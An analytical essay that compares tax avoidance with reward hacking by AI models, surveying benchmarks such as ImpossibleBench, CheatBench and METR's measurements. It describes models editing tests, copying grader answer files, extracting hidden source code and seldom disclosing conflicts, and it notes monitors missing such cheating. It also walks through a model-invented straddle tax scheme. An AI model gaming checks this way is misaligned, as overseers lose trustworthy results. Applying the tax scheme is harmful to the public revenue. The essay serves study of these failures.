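American tax law runs to hundreds of thousands of pages. Andrew Blair-Stanek, a law professor, and two AI researchers want to build Shelter Check, a tool that would find tax schemes before accountants and lawyers do. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) set out this goal, and *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested how close language models had come to it.

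They collected 36 schemes that Americans have used, 29 of them from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. They left out schemes that depend on doubtful valuations, such as the syndicated conservation easement. For each scheme, an expert spent at least nine hours writing out the relevant law, the taxpayer's starting position, the goal, the steps and the legal reasoning.

One test measured whether models could recognise a tax scheme that fails. The researchers changed one step in each of 36 schemes so that it could not work, then asked the models whether the altered scheme was at least arguable. A tax lawyer would reject all 36 schemes. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. Meta's Llama 3.3, an older kind of model that does not reason at length before answering, accepted 31.

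The researchers also asked two models from 2024 to invent schemes, giving them the law, the starting position and the goal but none of the steps. An expert judged 11 of o1-preview's 36 schemes workable and 7 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a straddle, a pair of bets in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. With invented figures, it works like this:

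1. The taxpayer owns 90 percent of a fund that holds a straddle. The fund sells the losing side for a loss of $100, and $90 of the loss goes on his tax return.
2. The other investors put in enough money to raise their share of the fund from 10 to 90 percent.
3. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning side for a gain of $100. Only $10 of it goes to the taxpayer.

He can now deduct a net loss of $80, although the two bets together lost nothing. Congress has restricted straddles, but the scheme avoids the restrictions because the fund sells both sides within one tax year. The other investors take on most of the gain, so the scheme presumably works only if they owe little tax on it.

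Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier version of the model's scheme. Advisers keep their plans secret, though, so somebody may have used it privately. The model also had a lot of help. The prompt supplied the legal texts behind a known scheme that used the same types of fund and bet, though the model still had to put the pieces together in a new way.

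In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) used the language model only to translate plain descriptions of companies and tax rules into code. An ordinary search program then tried thousands of arrangements of a multinational's subsidiaries. The complete arrangements all do the same business, so they should keep roughly the same profit after tax if the law has no loopholes, but some kept far more than others. The most profitable ones relied heavily on two Dutch provisions, which led the researchers to the "Dutch sandwich", a well-known way of moving profits through the Netherlands to a tax haven. They report no new scheme, and the search could only combine rules already put into code.

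In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o detected a known inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three prompting styles, and struggled without expert guidance. The models of 2026 are much stronger, so these tests probably understate what current models could find, but no comparable results for them seem to be public.

### Finding an exploit and using it

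Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked models to find exploits, so they measured ability. Reward-hacking tests measure whether a model cheats while doing another task, so the results depend on both its ability to find exploits and its tendency to use them. A model might find a loophole and not use it, or try to cheat and fail.

*Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports both attempted and successful cheating. The researchers gave each model 23 hacking exercises, first with baseline instructions and then with two stricter versions meant to discourage cheating.

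| Model and instructions | Exercises where it tried to cheat | Passed by cheating | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, baseline | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4, baseline | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4, severe | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Haiku, a small model, tried to cheat almost as often as GPT-5.4 but succeeded far less often. The last three rows describe one model, so ability is the same across them. Under stricter instructions, GPT-5.4 cheated less and solved many more exercises honestly, so it had probably been cheating on exercises it could solve.

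A model's tendency to exploit loopholes also depends on the setting. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes, and a model's rate of cheating in one type of game did not predict its rate in another. GPT-5.4 was one of the two best at winning without using the loopholes, which would be hard to guess from the hacking exercises.

The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on reward hacking as a consistent but weak positive signal. It treats models' ability to hack rewards as established and considers whether they would do so under natural conditions.

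### Stronger and weaker systems on the same task

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four environments where the reward did not quite match the designers' aim. In this early experiment, they varied the agents' ability by changing the size of the network, its training time, how finely the agent could control its actions and how clearly it could observe its surroundings. More capable agents often earned a higher reward but did worse at the real aim. In some cases the behaviour changed abruptly once ability passed a threshold. These were specialised agents, so the result may not carry over to language models with broad knowledge and safety training.

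*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives language models programming tasks that nobody can complete honestly. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while an altered test expects it to call 7 composite. A correct program fails that test, so any program that passes it has cheated. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions rather than the tests, and to stop if the two conflicted.

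Stronger models generally cheated more. GPT-5, which did best on the original tasks, cheated on 76 percent of one set of altered tasks. Instructions again made a large difference. On a simpler set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under loose instructions and 1 percent under the strictest. Under the strictest instructions, o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time, so some models respond to instructions much better than others.

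Researchers can also hold training fixed by varying how long a single model reasons before it acts. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), all the models tested this way used exploits more often at high reasoning effort than at low. The effect was weak, and the margins of error overlapped in three of six cases. Every model also cheated less with more reasoning in at least one environment, perhaps because it had time to reconsider.

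The evidence on model size is also mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that, in its environment, models cheated and learned what the scorer would accept only above a certain size. A model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated only 8 percent of the time and showed little sign of having learned what the scorer would accept. Safety training could partly stop a model from acting on what it had learned about the scorer. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models of up to 14 billion parameters showed the same basic pattern of reward hacking as smaller ones. All of these models are small by current standards.

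*CheatBench* (2026), the most direct recent comparison, plants clues that would let a model cheat and records whether the model finds them. Earlier models found fewer clues and also cheated less often on matched examples, so the newer models' higher cheating rates don't seem to come only from better searching. This supports the idea that stronger systems exploit more, but the study covers only four kinds of task, and newer models differ from older ones in training as well as ability.

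Current models cheat on about half of the *CheatBench* tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 49 percent in its developer's own software and 60 percent in general-purpose software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 52 and 49 percent respectively, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 42 and 97 percent. The software around a model can therefore matter more than the difference between two leading models.

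### When cheating distorts the measure of ability

Testing whether stronger models cheat more requires a measure of strength that cheating does not affect. METR (2026), which tests AI models, ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested using the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

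| How METR treats attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure |

The estimates differ so much because excluding the attempts where the model cheated leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measure of Sol's ability. Counting cheating as failure may understate that ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, as GPT-5.4 probably could. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do.

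According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Other test results that OpenAI shared led METR to think Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Sol's unusual amount of cheating therefore probably reflects its tendencies more than exceptional ability. OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating in its system card, the safety document it publishes with a model (Buntz 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

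### Newer models that cheat less

Anthropic's newer models often cheat less than its older ones, so ability alone doesn't decide how much a model cheats. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on 70 percent of the altered programming tasks, while the newer, more capable Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated on 54 and 48 percent. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent, and OpenAI's newer models showed less improvement than Anthropic's.

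*The Memory Trap* (2026) gives later figures for the same benchmark. Among runs that finished, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 88 percent, its successor Opus 4.8 in 60 percent and Fable 5 in 22 percent. The decline may not have been steady, because Opus 4.7's rate is higher than Opus 4.1's in the earlier study, though the set-ups differ. It was also easy to reverse in Opus 4.8, whose rate rose from 60 to 95 percent when the researchers gave it notes from earlier, harmless sessions.

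*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on data and programming tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking a shortcut. In one task, o3 had to search a large log file for certain entries, but it found a file meant for the grader that already listed them and copied the answer. The table shows five of the models. The harder versions of the tasks contain the same shortcuts but take more work to complete honestly.

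| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |

Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but o3 used exploits on the standard tasks and Opus 4.5 did not. Across all 13 models, the correlation between tasks solved and exploits used is about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

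Training seems to matter more. The two DeepSeek models started from the same base model, but the developer trained R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on examples of good answers. R1-Zero used exploits more than 20 times as often, although it solved only slightly more tasks. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. The Claude results suggest that developers can also reduce the tendency through training, but Anthropic's training changed in many ways between versions, and no test here isolates the cause.

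All 13 models used exploits more often on the harder tasks. A shortcut is more attractive when the honest solution takes more work, so a stronger model may cheat less on a given task because it finds the task easier. But people give stronger models harder work, which could make them cheat more again. Zhong and colleagues found instead that models were more likely to cheat on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Their tasks have no honest solution, so difficulty probably makes cheating harder, because the model has to understand more code first.

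The strongest models also showed the least reward hacking in *SpecBench*, but that result is harder to interpret. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the gap between a program's score on tests the model can see and its score on hidden tests. Almost all the models did well on the visible tests, while weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. A weak model that wrote poor code in good faith would show the same gap as one that deliberately wrote code to fit the visible tests, so the trend may partly reflect differences in competence.

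### Are stronger models' exploits subtler?

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, cheated mostly by editing the tests after Zhong and colleagues had told them not to, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one case GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that two contradictory tests both passed. Claude Opus 4.1 was better than o3 at avoiding some of these tricks, but it isn't clearly a weaker model, so the difference looks more like a result of the companies' training styles than of ability.

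Checkers also miss many cases of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to flag cheating in records where it had succeeded, the models caught 86 to 89 percent of cases on the simple tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on the complex ones. In one missed case, the cheating model had justified what it did as a way to keep older programs working. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. If stronger models' exploits are harder to spot, the comparisons between models understate how much more the stronger ones cheat.

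## Does the tax evidence support predictions about more capable AI systems?

Several writers have compared people who exploit rules with AI systems that do the same. The computer security expert Bruce Schneier does so at length in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), which treats the tax code as a program that takes a year's finances as input and returns the tax owed. Like any program, the tax code contains mistakes. One in the 2017 tax law raised the tax on some military death benefits, and some bereaved families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Nobody could use this bug to pay less tax. When somebody can profit from a bug, security researchers call it a vulnerability, and tax lawyers call it a loophole.

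Schneier defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. This definition excludes much of what keeps the richest Americans' tax rates low, since Congress intended full expensing and knows that owners can defer tax by not selling. Schneier also describes two dangers from AI. Someone might give a system the world's tax codes and tell it to find profitable loopholes, or a system with an ordinary goal might find a hack by itself. He thinks the second is more dangerous because people might never discover the hack.

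OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) introduces reward hacking with examples of people who claim subsidies meant for others or lie about a birthday to get free cake. OpenAI argues that greater intelligence won't solve the problem, since intelligent humans still exploit loopholes, and may make exploits more complex and harder to monitor. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues compare reward hacking to legal tax avoidance by a corporation with a large team of lawyers.

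Schneier and Stuart Russell disagree about why some people exploit rules more than others. In *Book Bite*, a summary of his book *A Hacker's Mind* (2023), Schneier says that the wealthy discover more hacks because they can devote more resources to the search and buy expertise. In a passage of *Human Compatible* (2019) quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Russell’s Human Compatible*, Russell says that people mostly leave loopholes alone because they understand the moral principles involved or "lack the ingenuity" to find them.

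None of these passages is based on data about who avoids tax. The detailed argument from the tax gradient to AI systems is therefore a reconstruction, and the passages may not share its faults.

### What corresponds to what

| Taxpayers | AI systems | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Income or wealth, which sets the stakes | Extra reward from using an exploit | A stronger model gains no more from passing a test than a weaker one |
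| Income that nobody else reports | Access to the tests or scoring code | Developers decide what a model can reach, while taxpayers partly choose their kind of income |
| Advisers | Tools, computing power and extra copies of the model | Clients hire advisers to cut tax, but a model usually has some other task |
| Measured ability, such as test scores at 18 | Scores on capability tests | Cheating can distort a model's score |
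| Audits | Evaluations | Evaluators can repeat a test many times, but a model may behave differently when it recognises one |

The match between income and reward matters most, because larger stakes can increase avoidance without any difference in skill, as the fixed-cost model showed. Among taxpayers, the richest have the most to gain from a scheme, but on a fixed task the weakest AI model often has the most to gain from a shortcut. Suppose a strong model passes a coding test honestly 90 percent of the time and a weak one 30 percent. An exploit that always works raises the strong model's pass rate by 10 points and the weak model's by 70. To that extent, the rise in avoidance with income gives no reason to expect stronger models to cheat more, unless people also give them harder tasks.

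Advisers are more like tools and computing power. A lawyer can sell one scheme to a hundred clients, much as an exploit that a model learns in training is present in every copy of the model. But some of the advantage of having advisers has little to do with finding loopholes. Schneier points out that lobbyists get provisions written into tax law for their clients, such as a special break for oil and gas partnerships in the 2017 law. He told Marketplace's *Inside the “Hacker” Culture of the Rich and Powerful* (2023) that rich people also hire lawyers to keep their hacks legal and unpatched. The closest AI parallel would be a system that helps write its own tests.

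Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, provide some direct evidence on whether the threat of an audit works on models as it does on taxpayers. They tested hypotheses from criminology on AI coding agents. Like Zhong and colleagues, they used small programming tasks that nobody can complete honestly because one test contradicts the instructions. For example, a function had to recognise palindromes while ignoring punctuation, but one test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

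In half of the 600 runs, the instructions said that a human auditor would review every change to the files. This notice had no statistically significant effect after Ozer and Nti corrected for testing several hypotheses at once, whereas Danish taxpayers declared more income after receiving a letter that threatened an audit. The comparison is slightly skewed against the notice, because two of the five models never cheated under any condition and so could not improve. Still, the result does not support the idea that AI models respond to the odds of detection as the economic model of evasion assumes.

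### More effort, more exploits?

The argument from tax avoidance to AI is strongest without any claim about individual talent. The argument is then that more effort and expertise lead to more and subtler exploits of a rule, whether a taxpayer, a law firm or a computer does the work.

An invented example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a tax rule has 20 obvious loopholes and 20 obscure ones. In each hour of searching, an adviser has a 10 percent chance of finding any particular obvious loophole and a 0.5 percent chance of finding any particular obscure one. After 10 hours, she will have found about 13 obvious loopholes and one obscure one. After 200 hours, she will have found all the obvious ones and about 13 obscure ones. The share of her discoveries that are obscure rises from 7 to 39 percent, although her skill has not changed.

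If her chance of finding each loophole were twice as high, she would need about half the time. Skill and effort can therefore substitute for each other, but only for loopholes she is able to understand. If a loophole depends on a branch of law that she cannot follow, she will not find it however long she works.

The tax evidence supports part of this claim. Rich people buy more expertise, and the arrangements they buy are harder for ordinary examiners to see through, as the hidden accounts and the disclosures of captive insurers showed. But researchers have counted the people who use schemes and do not seem to have counted how many schemes a given amount of legal work produces. For example, the 26,117 people who disclosed syndicated conservation easements all used versions of one idea. The richest Americans also get most of their tax savings in ways that require no search for schemes.

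Schneier's case of a person who tells an AI system to find loopholes fits the claim most closely, because the system does the work of a hired adviser. According to Digital Today, he suspects that major investment banks are already doing this in secret, though that is a guess. In a 2021 essay, he expected ambiguity in tax law to hold such systems back, because a computer needs rules and goals in a form it can process. Language models have since produced workable schemes from legal texts, which weakens that limit but doesn't remove it.

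Fratrič and colleagues ask whether AI could make tax planning broadly available. The fixed-cost example, in which concealment cost $100,000 and paid only for people with incomes above about $7.9 million, gives a rough idea of what might follow. If software provided the same protection for $100, concealment would pay for people with incomes above about $7,900. Most people at that level live on wages that their employers report, so they would still have little to hide, but a plumber or a shopkeeper might have much more. Cheap expertise could thus spread avoidance down the income distribution. Schneier expects AI to find a new loophole mainly because "some wealthy person wants to exploit it", but that would be true only if searches were expensive.

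Developers don't normally ask for exploits in their own objectives, so the parallel with a hired adviser is looser in AI training. But reinforcement learning is also a search, in which the system makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scores well. One OpenAI reasoning model discovered two exploits during training that worked in nearly all its training environments. Each time, the rate of cheating rose sharply until staff fixed the flaw. Without the fixes, further training would presumably have kept the exploits in use.

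The evidence on effort is therefore a moderately good reason to expect more exploits when a system spends more computing power on a flawed objective, but it doesn't show how many more. Extra computing power also helps a system do the task honestly, whereas a tax adviser's extra hours go entirely into reducing the tax. Experiments in which the same model reasoned for longer found only a weak increase in exploits.

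### Do abler individuals find more?

Russell's explanation implies that people who are more ingenious but no more scrupulous will exploit more loopholes. The Swedish study of conscripts offers some support, because more able men made greater use of a known way to take salary as dividends, but it provides no evidence that more able people find more new loopholes.

Tax data also suggest reasons people leave loopholes alone that Russell's sentence omits. An ingenious and unscrupulous employee may have nothing to exploit because her employer reports her salary. A dentist may fully understand captive insurance and decide that it would cost him more than it saved. We therefore learn little about these people's morals or intelligence from the fact that they pay their tax in full.

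The tax evidence can't settle whether more capable AI systems will find more exploits, so that prediction has to rest mainly on experiments with AI systems. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described the newest models' reward hacking as increasingly sophisticated, but later comparisons between models gave mixed results, partly because developers had trained some strong models to cheat less.

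### What a low detected rate can mean

Tax research has a more useful lesson about measurement, which is that a group can have a low detected rate of cheating either because it seldom cheats or because the checker seldom catches it. If we ignore false alarms, the detected rate equals the true rate multiplied by the share of cases the checker catches.

Random audits in the United States found that people just above the middle of the income distribution had not reported 4.6 percent of their income, compared with 0.6 percent for the top 0.01 percent. If the true rates of underreporting were equal, examiners must have caught only about an eighth as large a share of the unreported income at the top as in the middle. That is somewhat plausible, because the examiners noticed few of the hidden foreign accounts.

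The same arithmetic limits how much of a failed prediction a weak checker can explain. Suppose a checker reads the records of two AI models and flags 40 percent of the older model's runs and 4 percent of the newer one's. For the newer model to cheat as often, its cheating would have to be ten times as hard to catch. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, AI monitors caught, at worst, about half as large a share of the cheating on complex tasks as on simple ones. A drop of that size could explain a twofold difference in flag rates but not a tenfold one. Cheating by future systems may be much harder to detect, but anyone relying on that explanation would have to show it.

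Some tests largely avoid the problem. When no honest solution exists, as in Ozer and Nti's tasks, a pass proves that the model cheated, and nobody has to interpret its behaviour. Neither of the two Claude models in the study, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, cheated in any of its 120 runs. If we treat the runs as independent, each model's true cheating rate on such tasks is below about 2.5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That is good evidence about small programming tasks with one contradictory test, but weaker evidence about anything else, since Opus 5, the version before Opus 5.5, cheated on about half of the tasks in *CheatBench*, which plants different kinds of clues.

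The result also depends on the instructions. Ozer and Nti repeated the experiment with seven models and added one sentence giving the instructions priority over a contradictory test. No model cheated in any of the 280 runs. Perhaps some models had treated the conflict as a judgement call, much as an investor with a generous appraiser might. In the original experiment, the three models that cheated recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95 percent of runs but clearly disclosed it in only 27 percent.

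Asking a model what it would do is a much poorer test. Ozer and Nti also described workplace dilemmas to seven models, such as whether to mark a failing test as skipped to make the results look clean. When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut in only 1 of 700 cases. GPT-5.6 never chose it, but it cheated in 86 percent of its runs as a coding agent.

A clean result is more reassuring when the test catches a larger share of the models that use exploits. Suppose we initially think a model is as likely as not to use exploits, and the test never flags a model that doesn't. If the test catches 80 percent of the models that use exploits, a clean result raises the probability that the model doesn't use them from 50 to 83 percent. If it catches only 10 percent, the probability rises to 53 percent. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that methods for detecting deception may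 reveal it but cannot certify that a system has none. Training a system against the exploits a detector finds can make matters worse, because the system may be left with only those the detector misses.

But in this calculation a clean result never makes cheating more likely, however weak the test is. We would need separate evidence to conclude that a model with a clean record is cheating subtly. American researchers had such evidence from later disclosures and targeted audits. Schneier's example of Volkswagen shows how it can turn up. Engineers programmed the company's cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted. The cars passed for over ten years, until scientists at West Virginia University measured their emissions on the road.

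Developers can look for separate evidence by applying two detectors to the same runs. OpenAI compared an AI monitor that saw only a model's actions with one that also read its written reasoning, and the second caught far more cheating. The difference directly measures what the weaker monitor missed, but not what both missed. Estimates of unreported income that compare strict with lenient examiners likewise leave out income that both kinds of examiner miss.

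### Choice, repair and the range of human ability

Taxpayers differ from AI systems in ways that might undermine the whole comparison. Schneier notes that "humans know when they're hacking", whereas training can select an exploit without the AI system knowing that it is one. Findings about how penalties or conscience affect taxpayers therefore can't safely be applied to AI systems, but an exploit that scores well under a flawed rule can spread with or without that knowledge.

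Developers can also revise an AI system's objective much faster than a legislature can amend a tax law. Multinationals used the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" to avoid tax from roughly 2000 to 2020, according to Fratrič and colleagues. Tax authorities can sometimes move quickly. When the 2017 law capped the deduction for property taxes starting in 2018, some people tried to pay their 2018 bills early, and the IRS ruled before the end of 2017 that this mostly wouldn't work. But a developer who finds a flaw in a training environment can usually fix it without asking anybody.

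*AI Finds A Way* (2026) says developers have to change the reward if it is wrong, and fix the environment if the reward is sensible but a bug lets the agent bypass the challenge. Either repair can be quick, so a rate of exploitation that persists for decades in tax law need not persist in AI training.

The difference in speed helps only with exploits that somebody has noticed. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that even after a repair, when developers have penalised one bad behaviour, the system's next-best option may be a very similar behaviour that the penalty just fails to cover. Taxpayers don't always switch to a similar option. Norwegians who gave up their secret accounts in the amnesty did not seem to move to legal avoidance, but they had volunteered for the amnesty and may have been unusually willing to pay. AI could also speed up the search for loopholes more than it speeds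 up repairs to the law. Belfer Center's *Exploring a World of AI Hackers*, a short 2021 statement by Schneier, warns that no existing form of government could cope with a system that finds hundreds of tax loopholes. He adds that the same tools could test a bill for loopholes before it becomes law.

The most serious difficulty for any numerical prediction is that human ability covers a narrow range. The excess mass of Swedish men at the tax threshold was 1.07 in the bottom tenth of ability and 2.70 in the top tenth. If test scores follow a bell curve, the averages of these groups are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. For people 10 standard deviations above average, a straight line through the two figures gives an excess mass of about 6.5, while a curve that rises by the same percentage with each standard deviation gives about 24. Nobody is that able, so we cannot check which is closer.

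The true relation could also have a different shape from either curve. In the example of the 40 loopholes, the number found stops rising once the searcher has found them all, and a very able system might do the honest work so easily that it had no use for loopholes. The relation might also jump, as it did in some experiments by Pan and colleagues. Nor does an AI system have a single position on the human scale. Bengio and colleagues observe that current systems exceed people in some domains and fall short in others, so a system could be superhuman at reading tax codes but poor at judging which of its schemes a court would accept.
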